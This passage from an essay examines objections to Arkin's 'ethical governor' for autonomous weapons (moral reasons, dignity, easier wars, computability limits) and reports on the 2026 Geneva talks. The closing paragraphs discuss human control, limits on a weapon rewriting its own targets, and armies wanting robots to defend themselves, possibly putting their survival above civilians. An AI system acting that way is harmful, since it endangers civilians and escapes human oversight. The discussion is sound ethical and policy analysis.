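2. A machine can't act for moral reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when a good soldier would have made the same decision.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and attacks only enemy fighters. Most people would still find something wrong with sending him, even though he acts exactly as a decent soldier would.

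One reply is that the racist troubles us because he has bad reasons, whereas a robot has none. The philosophers can answer with the example of a soldier who feels nothing about killing. Many people would also hesitate to send him to war, though perhaps only because they don't trust him to keep obeying the rules.

A stronger reply is that a robot may not be the sort of thing that needs reasons. An artillery shell has none, so we ask about the reasons of the people who fired it. The objection therefore depends on whether the robot makes a decision of its own. It is hard to believe that a governor does this when it checks statements against a written list, but easier to believe it of a robot that uses a language model to judge what a rule means in a new situation.

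Purves and his colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. If a robot would prevent enough wrongful deaths, using it could be right overall. Their argument therefore raises the standard Arkin's robots must meet, and being slightly better than soldiers might not be enough.

Some critics also argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows one will sometimes go wrong where a thoughtful person wouldn't. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reach a related conclusion through mathematics. They modify the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway tram, so that one of two choices is clearly better but no program can work out which. Their proof uses the halting problem, which concerns whether a program will eventually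 stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every possible program. If the better choice depends on whether a particular program ever stops, a robot may be unable to identify it.

This means no governor can get every conceivable case right, but it doesn't count against Arkin's comparison with soldiers, because a soldier in the same artificial situation would have no reliable method either.

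### Dignity and respect

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, bases his objection on the person who dies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone kills a person, a human being should consider whether that death is justified.
2. Doing so requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. So if a machine makes the decision, the killing is arbitrary and violates the victim's dignity, even if the law permitted it.

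The usual reply is that much of ordinary warfare also fails this test. Artillery crews rarely know whom their shells will kill, and nobody considers each person individually. Asaro's supporters can say that an officer at least considered the target, but so has a commander who sends a robot against a particular column of tanks. The objection is much stronger against a robot with orders to attack any enemy soldier it finds over the next three days.

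Arkin's evidence also bears on dignity. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in the 2006 report agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, so leaving the decision to a human doesn't guarantee the victim either. A defender of Asaro could reply that those soldiers failed in a duty they had, whereas a robot can't have that duty. But a family choosing between the two might care less about this difference than about which was more likely to leave them alive.

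Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, sympathises with the dignity objection but warned in 2019 against relying on it alone, since people use the word "dignity" to mean different things. She thinks the objection works better alongside arguments about the law and the wider effects of autonomous weapons.

Sparrow's version avoids some of these difficulties by making respect partly a matter of custom. Taking off a hat shows respect only in some places, but someone who knows the local custom can still insult people by ignoring it. In his view, fighters owe even their enemies a minimum of respect, and sending a machine to kill them conveys that their lives don't deserve a person's attention. *Robots and respect* concedes that this gives the case against autonomous weapons weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but holds that they are strong enough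 to justify a prohibition.

If what counts as respect depends on custom, though, it can change. People might become used to autonomous weapons, as they became used to bombers, and Sparrow's objection would then lose its force. That gives armies a perverse reason to deploy the robots quickly. For now, the argument depends on how people understand being killed by a robot, and those who live where the robots would fight are best placed to say.

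### Easier wars and a harder ban

Even if every attack were lawful, robots could increase the total harm by making wars more common:

1. The fear of losing soldiers restrains governments from going to war.
2. Robots reduce that loss.
3. So governments with robots will start more wars.
4. The additional wars may kill more civilians than the robots' better conduct saves.

Matthias assumes that an American president would naturally like to fight wars without casualties. If governed robots reduced civilian deaths per war by 30%, a 43% increase in the number of wars would bring total civilian deaths back to about the same level (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). Nobody knows whether an increase of that size is likely.

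The same argument applies to body armour, cruise missiles and battlefield medicine, which few people want to ban. Fear of casualties can also stop a government from sending troops to prevent a genocide. But public concern about foreign civilians also restrains war, and an ethical governor, unlike body armour, may make that concern easier to overcome by letting a government promise clean attacks.

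The promise of an ethical weapon can also influence negotiations long before anyone builds one. In an interview for *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Asaro says that philosophers in this debate have to consider whether others could use their work to justify "some terrible new weapon". Governments do make such arguments. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting, Russia's delegate claimed that autonomous weapons already offered big advantages for humanitarian law, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

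An argument isn't wrong just because a government finds it convenient. If robots would save civilians, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. But Arkin's claim is about what robots could do after much more research, so it can't justify weapons that have no governor and that nobody has shown to be better than soldiers.

### What would remain with a perfect governor

If a governor always had accurate information and blocked every attack that broke its rules, the problem of telling fighters from civilians would be solved by definition. The responsibility gap would also shrink, because it concerns wrongful deaths and there would be fewer of them. The table shows what would happen to the other objections, and whether they apply to unarmed robots.

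| Objection | Perfect governor | Unarmed robots |
|---|---|---|
| The robot may make more mistakes than people | Disappears | Applies |
| The owner chooses the rules | Remains | Applies |
| The robot can't object to a bad rule | Remains | Applies |
| The robot has no moral reasons | Remains | Applies, but matters less |
| A machine's decision violates dignity or shows disrespect | Remains | Applies in care |
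| Robots make wars easier to start | Gets stronger | Applies to some military robots |
| The promise of ethical weapons weakens the case for a ban | Loses much of its force | Doesn't apply |

A perfect governor would strengthen the worry that robots make it easier to go to war, because it would remove more of the reasons for not fighting. It would weaken the worry that the promise of ethical robots hinders a ban, because that promise would have come true, although an army could still cite its perfect robots to defend its right to use imperfect ones.

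Matthias's point about interests applies almost unchanged to an understaffed care home that chooses its own robot's settings. Dignity matters there too, but residents can complain, switch the robot off or ask for a nurse, and the robot's mistakes are usually less final.

In an interview for *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), John Sullins, a philosopher who has written in favour of some military robots, wishes that researchers had worked out the bugs in artificial moral agents "in more innocuous situations first". Arkin chose war because it already has written laws. Starting with innocuous situations seems wiser for testing, since a bad rule about interrupting a conversation does little damage while engineers learn how to correct it.

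### The 2026 talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. An expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. Austria complained that late changes had removed important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

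The treaty's members met in November to decide on the next step. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations, but the members had not agreed to them when the meeting ended on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

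Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

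The expert group's drafts leave ethics to people rather than software. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December, calls for a human to assess the legal obligations and for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command. It states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines, and it never mentions built-in ethical reasoning. The group's chair listed human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability in his summary of the elements adopted in September, but did not list ethical software.

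The December draft does not forbid a governor, and a governor could help a state carry out some of the draft's measures. The draft would confine weapons to a defined area and to military objects, much as Arkin's kill zones and target classes do. It also favours weapons that can deactivate themselves, and the ethical adaptor deactivates the weapons when the guilt variable reaches its maximum. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, comments on a later draft from July and points to a requirement that such weapons be predictable, traceable and explainable. Readable rules would meet that requirement more easily than a neural network.

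The December draft would limit self-correction more tightly. Under it, a weapon may not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would rule out a robot that rewrote its own target definitions during a mission, but it is compatible with Arkin's rule that constraints change only between missions, with an explanation to the operator.

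On the day the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said the corresponding paragraph doesn't rule out autonomous functions within human-authorised limits, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Arkin's argument for restraint depends on the robot not putting its own survival first, but an army that has bought an expensive robot may want it to defend itself. The delegate added that states shouldn't have to share source code or training data, so outsiders would have no right to check how a governor weighs the robot's survival against a civilian's.
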